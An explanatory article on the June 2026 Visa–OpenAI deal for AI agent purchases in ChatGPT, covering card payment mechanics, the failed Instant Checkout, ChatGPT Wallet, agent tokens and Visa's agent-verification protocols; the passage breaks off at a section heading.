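# Visa payments in ChatGPT: the June 2026 deal that would let AI agents buy for users

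## Card payments, shopping agents and OpenAI's earlier checkout

On 10 June 2026 Visa, the largest payment network outside China, and OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, announced a plan to connect Visa's network to OpenAI's products so that AI agents could buy things with a customer's Visa card. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as finding and buying a product. At a company event that day, Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, described a customer asking ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150 and the chatbot finding and buying a pair (Associated Press, *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT, letting AI agents shop*, ABC News, 2026). Visa's card network dates back to 1958. OpenAI first tried to sell things inside ChatGPT in September 2025, and its first checkout lasted about half a year.

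### How a card payment works

An ordinary card payment involves five parties. The customer pays and the merchant sells. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, and the acquirer is the bank or processor that handles card payments for the merchant. Between issuer and acquirer sits the network, here Visa. (Visa calls this its "four-party" model, because it leaves itself out of the count.)

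Suppose the headphones cost $140. According to Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the merchant sends the transaction data to its acquirer when the customer presses the payment button. The acquirer sends the data to Visa, which sends it to the issuer. The issuer checks the customer's balance or credit line and approves or declines the payment, a step called authorization. Visa can make this decision for the issuer only if the issuer's systems are down.

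Settlement, the movement of money, comes afterwards. The issuer charges $140 to the customer's account, keeps an interchange fee, and pays the rest to the acquirer. The acquirer then pays the merchant $140 minus a larger fee, the merchant discount. With invented but plausible rates of 2% for interchange and 2.5% for the merchant discount, the issuer would keep $2.80, the acquirer would keep 70 cents, and the merchant would receive $136.50. Visa bills issuers and acquirers separately for its own services.

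The customer may still dispute the charge, perhaps because a thief used the card or the headphones never came. If the dispute succeeds, the payment is reversed, which the industry calls a chargeback. Forestell said that Visa would handle disputes over agent purchases with essentially its existing rules. *Visa partners with ChatGPT, enabling the chatbot to independently shop for you* (Sunil, 2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that he reduced those rules to two questions: whether the customer meant to buy, and whether the merchant handled the order properly. On his account, the awkward case is one where both answers are yes and "something happened in the middle that caused a problem."

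When an issuer authorizes a $140 charge, the merchant learns that the issuer will honour it, but not whether the customer wanted this pair of headphones. The difference rarely matters in ordinary online shopping, because customers place their own orders. When software places the order, the issuer can authorize a purchase the customer did not intend.

Visa runs the card network, writes its rules and sets the default level of the interchange fee, which goes to the card's issuer. It is not a bank, so it issues no cards, lends no money, sets no interest rates or fees for cardholders, and carries none of the credit risk if a cardholder fails to pay. When someone pays, Visa carries the authorization request and helps screen it for fraud, but one of nearly 14,500 financial institutions normally decides whether to approve it. Visa therefore cannot promise on its own that an agent's payment will go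 through, although the Associated Press wrote that it would "provide the payment authorization" for ChatGPT.

When a customer pays online, the merchant often receives a token instead of the 16-digit card number. A token is a substitute number with cryptographic data attached, and it works only in the setting for which Visa issued it, such as a phone's digital wallet or one shop's stored cards. A token stolen from that shop's database should therefore be useless elsewhere. Visa had issued more than 16 billion tokens by the end of September 2025, and tokens accounted for more than half of its e-commerce transactions that month. The company reports over 35% less fraud on payments with tokens, though some of that difference may arise because tokens tend to be used with safer phones and long-standing accounts. The same technique makes it possible to issue a token for one particular AI agent.

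### Recommending, filling in and paying

"Agentic commerce" is the industry's name for buying and selling in which AI agents search, choose or pay. These tasks carry very different risks, and much of the confusion in news coverage comes from treating them as the same.

An AI system that only recommends products can compare headphones and give the customer a link. A more capable agent can also put the headphones in the basket, enter the address and choose a delivery option, leaving the final click to the customer. It is an agent purchase only if the agent itself starts the payment, whether or not it first asks the customer to approve it. If the card issuer agrees to the payment, money leaves the customer's account.

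Forestell told the Associated Press in April 2025 that early shopping agents were good at finding products but had "tremendous trouble on payments", as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Visa wants to give AI your credit card to buy groceries*. He said the agents left customers to complete the purchase themselves. Forestell was selling a fix, so he had every reason to stress the problem. His description does fit what happened at OpenAI over the following year, though many shoppers turned out to be content to complete the purchase themselves.

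### Visa's programme of April 2025

Visa announced its remedy, Visa Intelligent Commerce, on 30 April 2025. It combined a set of tools for agent purchases with a partner programme. *Find and Buy with AI* (2025), Visa's press release for the launch, lists OpenAI among the partners, along with its AI rivals Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, as well as IBM, Samsung and the payments company Stripe. Visa offered agent developers tokens in place of card details, a way for customers to set spending limits and conditions, and, if the customer consented, access to information about past purchases.

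At least one partner was as interested in the purchase data as in the payments. Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, told the Associated Press that a customer's transaction history would let the company's chatbot base its recommendations on what that customer had bought. Pilot projects began on the day of the announcement, and Visa expected wider use in 2026.

OpenAI had nominally been a Visa partner for more than a year before the June 2026 deal, but it built its first checkout with Stripe.

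### Instant Checkout, September 2025 to March 2026

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. Users in the United States could buy from American Etsy sellers inside the chat, one item at a time. OpenAI said that more than a million merchants on Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, were "coming soon". On 14 October, Walmart announced that it would join too, and presented the move as the end of the search bar and the long list of results (Walmart, 2025).

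OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes how the earlier checkout worked. When a user asked a shopping question, ChatGPT showed products from across the web. If the merchant took part, the user could tap "Buy" and confirm the order, the address and the card. ChatGPT then sent the order to the merchant's systems using the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a common format that OpenAI had developed with Stripe and published for anyone to use. The merchant accepted or declined the order, charged the customer through its usual payment provider, shipped the goods and handled any returns. The payment token that ChatGPT passed along worked only for a specific amount at a specific merchant.

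OpenAI called Instant Checkout a first step toward agentic commerce. The Stack's *OpenAI launches shopping inside ChatGPT* said at the time that the term looked premature, since a human still brought up the product and clicked the button. That seems right. Instant Checkout was closer to a checkout page that ChatGPT had filled in than to an agent with its own card, and OpenAI itself stressed that users confirmed every step.

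OpenAI's launch post mentioned only that merchants would pay "a small fee" on completed purchases. The 4% rate became public in January 2026, when a Shopify spokesperson gave it to The Information, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics* gives the start date as 26 January. Choudhary (2026), in *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee if customers buy*, noted that the fee came on top of what Shopify's merchants already paid for the platform and card processing, while Google and Microsoft charged nothing extra for sales through their chatbots. The Associated Press later wrote, without qualification, that Instant Checkout charged merchants 4%. That claim is well founded for Shopify's merchants, but Etsy and Walmart could negotiate for themselves and may have paid a different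 rate.

The date OpenAI's earlier checkout ended is also slightly unclear. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* dates its removal to 4 March 2026, for both Shopify merchants and other retailers. But on the same day Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of its AI projects, told an investor conference that the Walmart version would be gone "by this time next month", according to Claw Times, a minor site citing CNBC. Walmart's checkout was presumably still running when he spoke.

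OpenAI confirmed the change on 24 March in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). The company wrote that Instant Checkout had at first been less flexible than it wanted, and that merchants would now use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products. The Associated Press described Instant Checkout as "retired", which is accurate enough for ordinary shoppers. An OpenAI spokesperson instead said it was "moving to Apps", small programs that retailers build to run inside ChatGPT, according to Retail Insight Network's *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps*. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* noted that OpenAI's technical documentation still listed the feature for approved partners.

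### Why Instant Checkout failed

The Associated Press gives two reasons: the process was prone to errors, and few merchants adopted it because of the fee. OpenAI had promised a million merchants, but Shopify's president told investors on 3 March that only around a dozen were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

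It is less clear whether the fee kept merchants away. Shopify's merchants faced the 4% charge for little more than five weeks before OpenAI pulled the feature, although some may have held back earlier because they did not know how much "a small fee" would be. Merchants also had to apply to take part, so OpenAI's pace in admitting them may explain some of the shortfall. If OpenAI was right that a merchant already using Stripe could turn on the feature with a single line of code, the technical work should not have been the obstacle.

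A bigger problem for the fee explanation is that the merchants who did join sold little. Shoppers never saw the fee, and OpenAI said it did not affect prices, so it cannot have put them off. Etsy had millions of items on offer from the start, but its spokesperson told Modern Retail that the channel had not produced a large volume of sales (*What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout*, 2026). At Walmart, the conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was three times lower for products sold inside ChatGPT than for those that required clicking through to Walmart's website. That figure, which Danker gave to WIRED, is the best published on Instant Checkout, but it does not come from a controlled test. Walmart sold only a selection of its goods inside the chat, and those goods may have differed from the rest in ways that affected the conversion rate.

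Danker's own explanation was that Instant Checkout handled only one item at a time. He said customers feared that five purchases would arrive in five boxes, and did not want to pay for one item separately when they had others waiting in their Walmart carts. OpenAI had said at launch that multi-item baskets would come next, but Walmart's customers evidently still did not have them.

Retailers had a longer list of complaints. An executive at a large specialty chain told Modern Retail in October 2025 that the feature would need live stock information, coupons, promotions, loyalty points, store pick-up and the collection of customer data before it was ready for general use. The publication concluded in March that the feature never met those requirements. When the Associated Press mentioned errors, it may have been referring partly to the lack of live stock information, though its story gives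 no examples. Some of the other requirements are about control. Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the research firm Circana, said that retailers want the chance to show customers their other products, and that a retailer that hands over the checkout only replenishes what people already buy.

Together, the merchants' statements suggest that the fee was a secondary problem. It may help explain why so few shops signed up, but it does not explain why people who could already buy inside ChatGPT bought elsewhere. OpenAI's staff had reportedly also noticed that users researched products in the chat but did not buy them there. The later deal with Visa could do a great deal to ease the shortage of merchants, since Visa cards work at more than 175 million merchant locations, provided those merchants let agents in, but it would not by itself give anyone a reason to pay inside a chat.

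By late March 2026, ChatGPT had gone back to recommending products. Target, Best Buy, The Home Depot and other large chains were supplying it with product data, and Walmart had an app inside ChatGPT that used Walmart's own payment system. Gap, by contrast, announced that shoppers could buy its clothes inside Google's Gemini. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) treated this as an early test of whether people's habits would change. Shopify's merchants remained visible in ChatGPT, but OpenAI's help page *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT* directs buyers to the merchant's own online store to check out.

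## What Visa and OpenAI announced, and what has been released since

Visa (2026) announced its agreement with OpenAI on 10 June in a press release, *Visa Partners with OpenAI to Power the Next Generation of AI Commerce*. It published a longer explainer the same day, *How Visa is Partnering with OpenAI to Build the Future of Agentic Commerce* (2026). Neither document described a product that anyone could use yet. OpenAI was trying payments again, this time with a card network, eleven weeks after it confirmed that ChatGPT would go back to recommending products.

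On 13 November 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with Visa, Mastercard and American Express. As of early December, it is still open only to some paying subscribers in the United States.

### Who supplies what

In June Visa committed to supplying its payment network, tokens and fraud monitoring. In the explainer it added agent identification, which would let merchants and banks tell that a payment comes from a recognised AI agent. It also said it would tie each token to a particular agent and use, making it an agent token. These payments would run on the same system as Visa's other transactions, which number more than 300 billion a year.

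Visa's two texts give much less space to OpenAI's part, which they mostly call "OpenAI's interface". The Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried, reported that OpenAI would provide the technology that lets agents interact, make decisions and start purchases in ChatGPT. In Forestell's headphones example, OpenAI's software would choose the pair and place the order, and Visa would carry the payment request to the customer's bank.

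It is harder to tell which company enforces the limits that a user sets. In its release, Visa promised that transactions would stay within the user's permissions and controls, "such as spending limits, merchant categories or required approvals", but did not say who would enforce them. These were examples, so Visa was not promising that users would approve every purchase. In its explainer, Visa says that it enforces the controls itself. That is plausible for a spending limit, since Visa sees the amount of every payment that crosses its network. It is less obvious for an approval, which a user would presumably give inside ChatGPT.

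Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reported that Visa would also handle chargebacks and refunds. Chargebacks do follow Visa's rules, but merchants normally issue refunds, and OpenAI left returns to them when it launched its wallet in November.

The announcement did not make the arrangement exclusive. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, told Axios that the integration would help OpenAI "and then over time other platforms" build better ways to shop. OpenAI did not limit itself to Visa either, since its November product also included Mastercard and American Express.

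### Codex, business payments and credit

Visa and OpenAI also said they intended to "explore" several things, which is not a firm commitment, including payments inside Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing and running software. For example, a Codex agent building a weather app might need a paid data feed. Normally it would have to stop and ask a person to open an account. Under the plan that Axios described, the agent could eventually buy the feed or more computing power itself, within limits set by the user. Visa would provide what it calls "payment primitives", which are basic payment functions that developers can build into their own programs, along with signals that identify the agent.

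The plans for business customers cover procurement, invoicing, bill payment, and reconciliation, which is the matching of payments to invoices. Companies may be easier customers for this than shoppers, because a firm that reorders the same supplies every month already has written rules on who may spend how much and with which supplier. An agent can follow those rules more easily than it can guess which headphones a shopper would like. The Associated Press described a competing Mastercard plan for agents that buy services for a company, with the example of a coffee shop that authorizes an agent to buy advertising for a launch.

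The vaguest item appears only in the explainer, where Visa wrote that future applications "may include" cardholder benefits and "premium consumer and small business credit product experiences". This could mean an OpenAI-branded credit card with rewards for ChatGPT users, but that is a guess. Any such product would have to come from a bank, and Visa didn't name one.

### What the companies did not disclose

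Visa and OpenAI did not disclose the financial terms of their agreement or details of the fees that merchants or customers would pay. Leaving out the fee details was a large omission, given what happened with the 4% fee on Instant Checkout. The companies also gave no launch date and showed no user interface, as The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* pointed out. Visa referred to consumers and businesses "worldwide" but did not name any countries or say which Visa cards would qualify.

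Some of the missing details were probably undecided rather than secret. According to Axios, the companies did not yet know exactly what the service would look like for users. Birwadker compared it to Apple Pay and to Shop Pay, Shopify's service for paying with a stored card. The Next Web found a warning on Visa's product page that the system was still "in the process of deployment" and that the final version "may not contain all of the features described".

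### How the press reported it

People who read only the news stories could easily have concluded that the service was already running. The Associated Press reported Visa as saying that it "has embedded" its payment network inside ChatGPT, but Visa wrote in its release that its payment capabilities "will be integrated" into OpenAI's products. A few paragraphs later, the same Associated Press story said the collaboration "will allow" users to link their cards. Quartz (2026) went further, saying that ChatGPT users "can connect" their Visa cards, although there was no product that let them do this.

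Other outlets were more careful. The headline of Hale (2026), *OpenAI agents will soon be able to make Visa payments for you*, at least placed the service in the future, though "soon" was a guess. The most accurate wordings were "could", in eWeek's *Visa, OpenAI Partnership Could Let ChatGPT Agents Shop for Users* (2026), and "eventually", in Axios.

Visa is partly to blame for the confusion. It wrote in its release that transactions "will use" tokens, but in the explainer, published the same day, it wrote that transactions under the partnership "use" them and that it had "now extended" its security tools to shopping by AI. The present tense may have been fair for Visa Intelligent Commerce as a whole, which had been running pilot projects with other partners since April 2025, but not for ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Visa will power agentic card payments on ChatGPT*, written after the announcement,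 still described true agentic commerce as largely unavailable to consumers.

### July to October 2026

Seven weeks later, the deal had made no visible progress. On Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 28 July, chief executive Ryan McInerney said that Visa "will provide" its network, credentialing capabilities and security infrastructure to OpenAI, which repeats the June release almost word for word. He used the present tense for Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, saying that Visa "is enabling" new ways to pay there. The choice of tense is weak evidence, but it fits with everything else known about the summer, when OpenAI had an agreement with Visa but had not released a payment product.

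By late October, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners "in production" and expected the number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). In software, "in production" usually means that a system has left testing and is handling real work. It is unclear from the total whether OpenAI was among the partners. Customers could not use ChatGPT Wallet until it was released 17 days later, but OpenAI's connection to Visa may well have been finished by then and even carrying test purchases.

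### ChatGPT Wallet, November 2026

In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI announced the launch of a wallet that works inside dots, its personal AI agents. A user adds a card once. When the dot has found something to buy, the user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The dot pays with the token, and the charge goes to the real card. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), neither the dot nor the merchant receives the real card details, and each approval leaves a record of what the user authorized.

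Birwadker's comparison with Apple Pay turned out to be a good one. Apple Pay works in more or less the same way, with a stored card, a glance at the phone and a substitute card number, but here software has done the shopping.

OpenAI calls this the first wallet that lets agents pay without access to the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. That claim is narrower than it sounds, because Instant Checkout already used a restricted token and asked users to confirm each order. The wallet differs in that the user approves a list of items and the merchant can take the payment through its existing checkout. In principle, this addresses the complaint from Walmart's Daniel Danker about five purchases in five boxes.

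The wallet is very probably the first result of the June agreement. Visa helped build it, the network supplies tokens as Visa had promised, and the user has to give approval, which is one of the controls Visa had listed. But OpenAI introduced the wallet as joint work with three networks, while the June headlines had led people to expect a Visa product. Newsroom America's summary of the launch quotes executives from Mastercard and American Express but nobody from Visa.

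The wallet also does less than Visa and OpenAI described in June. Of the three controls that Visa gave as examples, only approval was part of the purchase process at launch. Spending limits and category restrictions belong to a later stage, when OpenAI expects users to delegate purchases entirely, within preset limits. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) also relays a CNBC report that OpenAI is taking no cut of purchases for now, which answers one of the questions about fees from June, at least temporarily.

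OpenAI describes the wallet as a way for agents in "ChatGPT Work, Codex, and dots" to pay, but it opened the wallet in dots first. The coding agent that buys its own data feed is therefore still a plan, as is the credit product.

### Who can use the wallet

At launch, users had to be at least 18, live in the United States, hold an eligible card from a US issuer, and subscribe to ChatGPT Pro, one of OpenAI's more expensive plans. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) lists Visa, Mastercard and American Express cards as accepted. OpenAI said it was starting small to learn from real use.

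It is a small start for a company of OpenAI's size. About 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, and Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) puts the number of paying users at nearly 100 million by the end of September. Pro subscribers in the United States are only some of those paying users.

The first expansion, for American Express customers, came within three weeks. On 4 December, Apetrei (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that OpenAI and American Express had begun to open the wallet to US subscribers on ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan, if they had access to dots. The expansion covers consumer and small-business cards that American Express itself issues in the United States. It is unclear whether Plus subscribers with Visa cards can use the wallet yet.

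If they cannot, the structure of the card business might explain why. American Express runs a network and also issues many of the cards on it, so it can decide alone for those cards. Visa depends on its issuers, so it would probably need more time to include its cardholders, whatever OpenAI wanted. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that "Visa is in ChatGPT" applies to every Visa card.

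In December 2025, Visa predicted that millions of consumers would use AI agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season. OpenAI released its wallet six weeks before Christmas, only to subscribers of one plan in one country. If Visa's forecast comes true, most of those purchases will probably have gone through other companies' agents.

### How dots pay

OpenAI launched dots before the wallet, in September 2026, for its higher-paying subscribers and opened them to people on the $20-a-month plan on 2 December, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). A dot can browse the web and send email without a request each time, and it can make purchases through accounts its user has connected.

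So a dot has two ways to buy, and only one clearly involves Visa and OpenAI's joint work. If a user connects an account at an online shop, the dot can order through that account, and the shop would presumably charge the card already on file. If that is a Visa card, Visa's network carries the payment, as it would if the user had placed the order directly. But Visa and the bank would not necessarily know that an agent placed it. Dots could buy this way before November, but those purchases are not evidence that the Visa integration was live.

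With ChatGPT Wallet, the network issues a token for the purchase after the user has approved it, so the network knows from the start that an agent is involved. A token in the form of a card number should also work at a shop where the user has never bought anything, unlike a shop account. Chaya Nayak, who leads product for monetization and payments at OpenAI, described the wallet to CNBC as the next step after product discovery, for someone who has found a product and wants to buy it. In March, ChatGPT sent that person to the merchant's website, but now a dot can go there instead.

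### What "any merchant that accepts Visa" means

The most ambitious claim in the June coverage came from the Associated Press, which said agents would be able to buy at "potentially any merchant that accepts Visa". The phrase appears in neither of Visa's texts. Visa offered merchants "a streamlined way to accept" payments from agents, which suggests that merchants might have to do something first. Many of the merchant locations that Visa counts are also physical shops, which a web-browsing agent cannot visit.

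The claim has a sound technical basis for online shops. The token has a number, a security code and an expiry date, just as a card does, so a shop that takes Visa cards can process it without new checkout software. This is the main improvement on Instant Checkout, which was open only to merchants that OpenAI had admitted.

Online shops may block a dot before it reaches the checkout, because they have spent years building defences against automated buyers, such as the programs touts use to buy up concert tickets. OpenAI warns that some websites may block agents unintentionally. If a dot does reach the checkout, the shop's fraud screening may still flag a legitimate order and decline or cancel it, and the customer's bank still has to authorize the payment. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) concludes that merchants will have to do most of the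 adjusting.

OpenAI published a guide for merchants, the Commerce Partner Playbook, alongside the wallet. In it, OpenAI asks merchants to set up their firewalls to recognise Web Bot Auth, which lets agents sign their requests so that websites can check where they come from. It also asks merchants to work with their payment and fraud-screening companies on recognising agent purchases. OpenAI is working directly with several of these companies, including Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe for payments and Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd for fraud. This direct work may help more than the guide, since one change at a company like Stripe can reach a great many shops, whether or not they have read the guide.

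None of this helps where a merchant does not want agents. United Airlines said two days before the wallet's launch that it would block them from booking tickets, Constantin reported, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. Both companies accept Visa, but for now a cardholder cannot use an agent to buy from either.

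## How an agent would pay with a Visa card

At merchants that allow AI agents, an agent would pay with an agent token, a substitute card number that Visa issues to one registered agent to make purchases for one cardholder. Visa says on its product page for AI agents that only that agent can use the token, and only to buy things for that cardholder.

Visa can already restrict ordinary tokens to one phone, merchant or type of transaction, so restricting a token to an agent is a small step. A company that wants agent tokens has to register with Visa under the type "AI_AGENT", so Visa should be able to tell from the token that software is making the purchase. Credit, debit and prepaid cards can have agent tokens if the card supports tokens.

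### Agent tokens compared with other stored cards

An agent token is easy to confuse with other ways of storing a card or limiting its use. The differences are clearest after a theft.

| What the thief copies | What it is | What the thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Card number saved at a shop | The real number and its expiry date | Try it at other online shops until the bank blocks the card. Card industry rules forbid shops to keep the security code, so some attempts will fail. |
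| Phone wallet token | A substitute number that works from one phone | Very little without the phone and the owner's face, fingerprint or passcode. |
| Prepaid virtual card | A separate card number with its own balance | Spend whatever is left on it, at any shop that takes it, unless the issuer has restricted the card. |
| Agent token | A substitute number that works for one agent | Very little if Visa's checks work, because the shop and the amount have to match what the agent asked for. |

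Tokens are hard to reuse partly because each payment includes a one-time code called a cryptogram. Visa says it is "virtually impossible" to replay the same data in a later transaction.

A thief who takes control of the agent is more dangerous than one who copies a number, because the agent can request new payment details from Visa. An agent token also has no balance, so a thief could spend as much as the real card allows, or up to any lower limit the user has set. A cautious user could link the token to a prepaid card, whose balance would cap the loss even if every other control failed.

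### Adding the card

Forestell's customer, who wants wireless headphones under $150, would first have to give the agent a card. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) explains the process to companies that build agents. The customer enters the card details, and the agent sends Visa an enrolment request with the customer's phone number, another identifier such as an email address, and information about the device. Visa creates a token marked "PENDING", which the agent cannot use to pay until the customer has shown that the card is theirs.

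Visa asks the bank that issued the card whether to accept it on the customer's device. If the bank wants more proof before agreeing, it can send a one-time code by text message, email or online banking, or ask the customer to confirm in its app or by phone. The customer then creates a passkey, a cryptographic key tied to the device that they unlock with something like a fingerprint. On later purchases with the same card and device, the passkey replaces the code.

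The customer sees little of this. *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide from Basis Theory, which stores card details for developers, lists five screens for a Visa user: choosing a way to verify, entering the code, agreeing to a passkey, creating it, and approving the purchase.

The weak point is the bank's first check, because a passkey only confirms that the person who enrolled the card has come back, even if that person was a thief with stolen card details. Visa estimates that fraudulently issued tokens caused $809 million in losses worldwide in 2025. That figure covers tokens in general, and agents were probably a tiny part of it, but the same fraud would work with an agent if the bank failed to stop the thief. The issuer can suspend or delete the token afterwards, as Visa allows for any token on its cards.

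### Recording what the customer asked for

The customer now asks for the headphones. Visa's guide includes a very similar sample request, for positively rated men's black running shoes in size 10.5 with a limit of $150. The agent turns the request into a record that Visa calls a purchase intent. The record must include a description, an expiry time and an amount above which the payment should fail. It can also include a preferred merchant, a quantity and the customer's own words. The customer confirms the request by verifying their identity, and Visa returns a reference number that links the later steps to the request.

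The customer's own words are optional. If the agent writes the description, a request for "comfortable wireless headphones for running" could be recorded as "headphones". In the guide's sample code, the customer's words are "Authorize payment to Best Buy" and the spending limit is $10,000. These are only placeholder values, but they show how little detail a valid instruction needs. There is room for much more, since Visa's current documentation allows encrypted instructions of up to 512,000 bytes, enough for tens of thousands of words.

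Visa's documents also differ on when the customer confirms. In the developer guide, the customer confirms the request first and then picks from the agent's shortlist. On the product page, a fictional cardholder called Julie picks a pair of shoes and then confirms with her passkey. The order matters if the customer later complains. Confirming a particular item at a particular price, as Julie does, is much better evidence of what the customer wanted than confirming "headphones under $150", as in the guide.

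In both versions the customer chooses the product. Forestell's example, in which ChatGPT finds a pair and buys it, goes further than either.

### Paying the shop

Suppose the customer settles on a pair that costs $140 in total. The agent asks Visa for payment details for this one purchase and supplies the instruction's reference number, the exact amount, and the shop's name, country and web address. Visa checks the agent's digital signature and compares the request with the instruction. A request for a $160 pair should fail this check. If everything matches, Visa releases the token with a cryptogram.

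An optional setting controls how long the one-time data lasts. The guide's sample code sets it to 10,080 minutes, or a week, which seems long for an agent that is about to pay.

The agent then gives the shop the payment details, either by typing them into the guest checkout or by sending them through a direct software connection if the shop has one. An ordinary checkout form has no box for a cryptogram, which may be why the tokens in ChatGPT Wallet come with their own security code.

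From here the payment takes the usual route, from the shop's acquirer through Visa to the customer's bank. On the way, Visa also checks that the shop's request for authorization matches the agent's earlier request for payment details. This would reveal a different amount if a dishonest shop tried to charge $1,400 for the headphones, or a different merchant if a thief used the token at another shop.

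Matching the merchants is hard because the agent identifies the shop by its name and web address, while the acquirer uses its own identifier for the same business. Visa says on the product page that "a mechanism must be available" to link them, which suggests that it had not finished building one when it wrote the page. Without a reliable link, Visa could still compare the amounts but might not know whether the right shop was requesting the money.

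The issuer has the last word, and can decline even a payment that matches perfectly.

### The record of the purchase

After the payment goes through, the agent reports the shop, the amount and a reference code to Visa. Visa replies that the purchase is "COMPLETED" and attaches digitally signed data. The signature makes later tampering detectable, which is useful if the customer disputes the charge.

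Visa does not require an agent to name the product, either in this report or in the earlier request for payment details. The agent can choose to include the product, its price and the shop's refund policy. A record with only the required fields might therefore show that the customer wanted headphones for up to $150 and that an electronics shop charged $140, but not what the shop sold.

### Which steps apply to ChatGPT

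The steps above come from Visa's general documentation for Visa Intelligent Commerce, and ChatGPT may not follow all of them. Visa wrote the developer guide for businesses that run an agent on their own website and take payment through their own system, whereas a dot buys from other companies' shops. In the December 2025 version, Visa still described the passkey service as a pilot that "might contain bugs or unfinished work".

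Visa has confirmed that the OpenAI deal includes agent tokens, authorization, agent identification and fraud monitoring. The launch of ChatGPT Wallet showed that the user approves the purchase and that this approval is recorded. As in Julie's purchase, the user sees the items and the total before approving.

It is unclear how a ChatGPT user proves that a newly added card is theirs, what the recorded instruction contains, and whether Visa makes both comparisons on every wallet purchase. The general documentation is probably a fair guide, though not proof, because Visa would have good reason to reuse what it has already built.

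Visa says its tools already power Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature and Meta's smart autofill, and that more than 150 issuers are testing agent payments.

### How a shop recognises an approved agent

A shop's first difficulty comes well before payment, when an unknown program opens its website. The program might be shopping for a customer, copying prices or testing stolen cards. Websites have traditionally sorted such visitors by internet address and by a label that each browser or program sends about itself. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for websites, points out that a program can fake both.

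Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol relies on a digital signature instead. Visa and Cloudflare announced it on 14 October 2025, with Shopify, Stripe and Microsoft among the launch partners, according to Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained*. An approved agent has a private key, which its operator keeps secret, and a matching public key that shops can look up. The agent signs its request with the private key. The shop reconstructs the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. A bot that only copies the agent's name will fail the check, as will a request altered along the way.

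The agent also sends information about its task. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes three kinds: whether the agent is there to browse or buy, whether its user already has an account with the shop, and, optionally, payment data. If the user consents, the agent can also pass on an email address or loyalty number, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, the notes that accompany its sample code. The headphones customer could then collect points as usual. Retailers had wanted loyalty points and customer data, among other things, from Instant Checkout, so this part of the protocol may matter as much to them as the security.

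A shop does not have to check signatures itself, because a company like Cloudflare can do it before the request reaches the website. Visa's *From bot to buyer* argues that merchants cannot build a separate connection for every AI platform, so they need a common standard. The argument serves Visa's interests, but it is sound, especially for small shops.

Visa's protocol builds on Web Bot Auth, the signing method that OpenAI asks merchants to recognise, so a shop may be able to identify an OpenAI agent without adopting the rest of the protocol. Visa requires companies that connect directly to Visa Intelligent Commerce to join the protocol and register their agents. If OpenAI connected directly, its agents should be in Visa's registry.

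### The Agentic Directory and Agent Score

A signature is useful only if the shop knows which agents to trust. On the day of the OpenAI announcement, Visa (2026) introduced the Agentic Directory, which lists agents and merchants it has verified as legitimate. Including merchants is sensible because an agent searching for cheap headphones could easily end up at a fake shop.

Visa's naming is confusing. The subtitle of the same release uses "Agentic Registry", while McInerney said "Agent Directory" on the July earnings call. Visa also uses its Visa Agent Registry Service to check an agent's signature before releasing payment details. The directory and the registry service may share data, but Visa's descriptions don't make the connection clear.

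Agent Score has an even more misleading name, because it tests websites, not agents. Visa created it with a company called New Generation to let merchants check whether AI agents can navigate their sites, understand them and complete tasks there. A headphones shop might learn that agents get stuck on the delivery page, but it would not learn whether a particular agent has a history of bad orders.

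Other companies do try to rate agents. In April 2026, the credit bureau Experian launched a registry that continuously scores agents on their behaviour, according to theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau*. Worldpay, a payment processor, also scores agents across the merchants it serves. It says that approval under one of the verification schemes run by Visa, Mastercard and Cloudflare does not carry over to the others, so merchants must reconcile separate lists of approved agents by hand. Worldpay sells a competing service, but the problem seems real. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale*, based on an interview with a Visa executive, still described identifying legitimate agents without weakening fraud controls as an unresolved problem.

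### What the Token Assurance Framework adds

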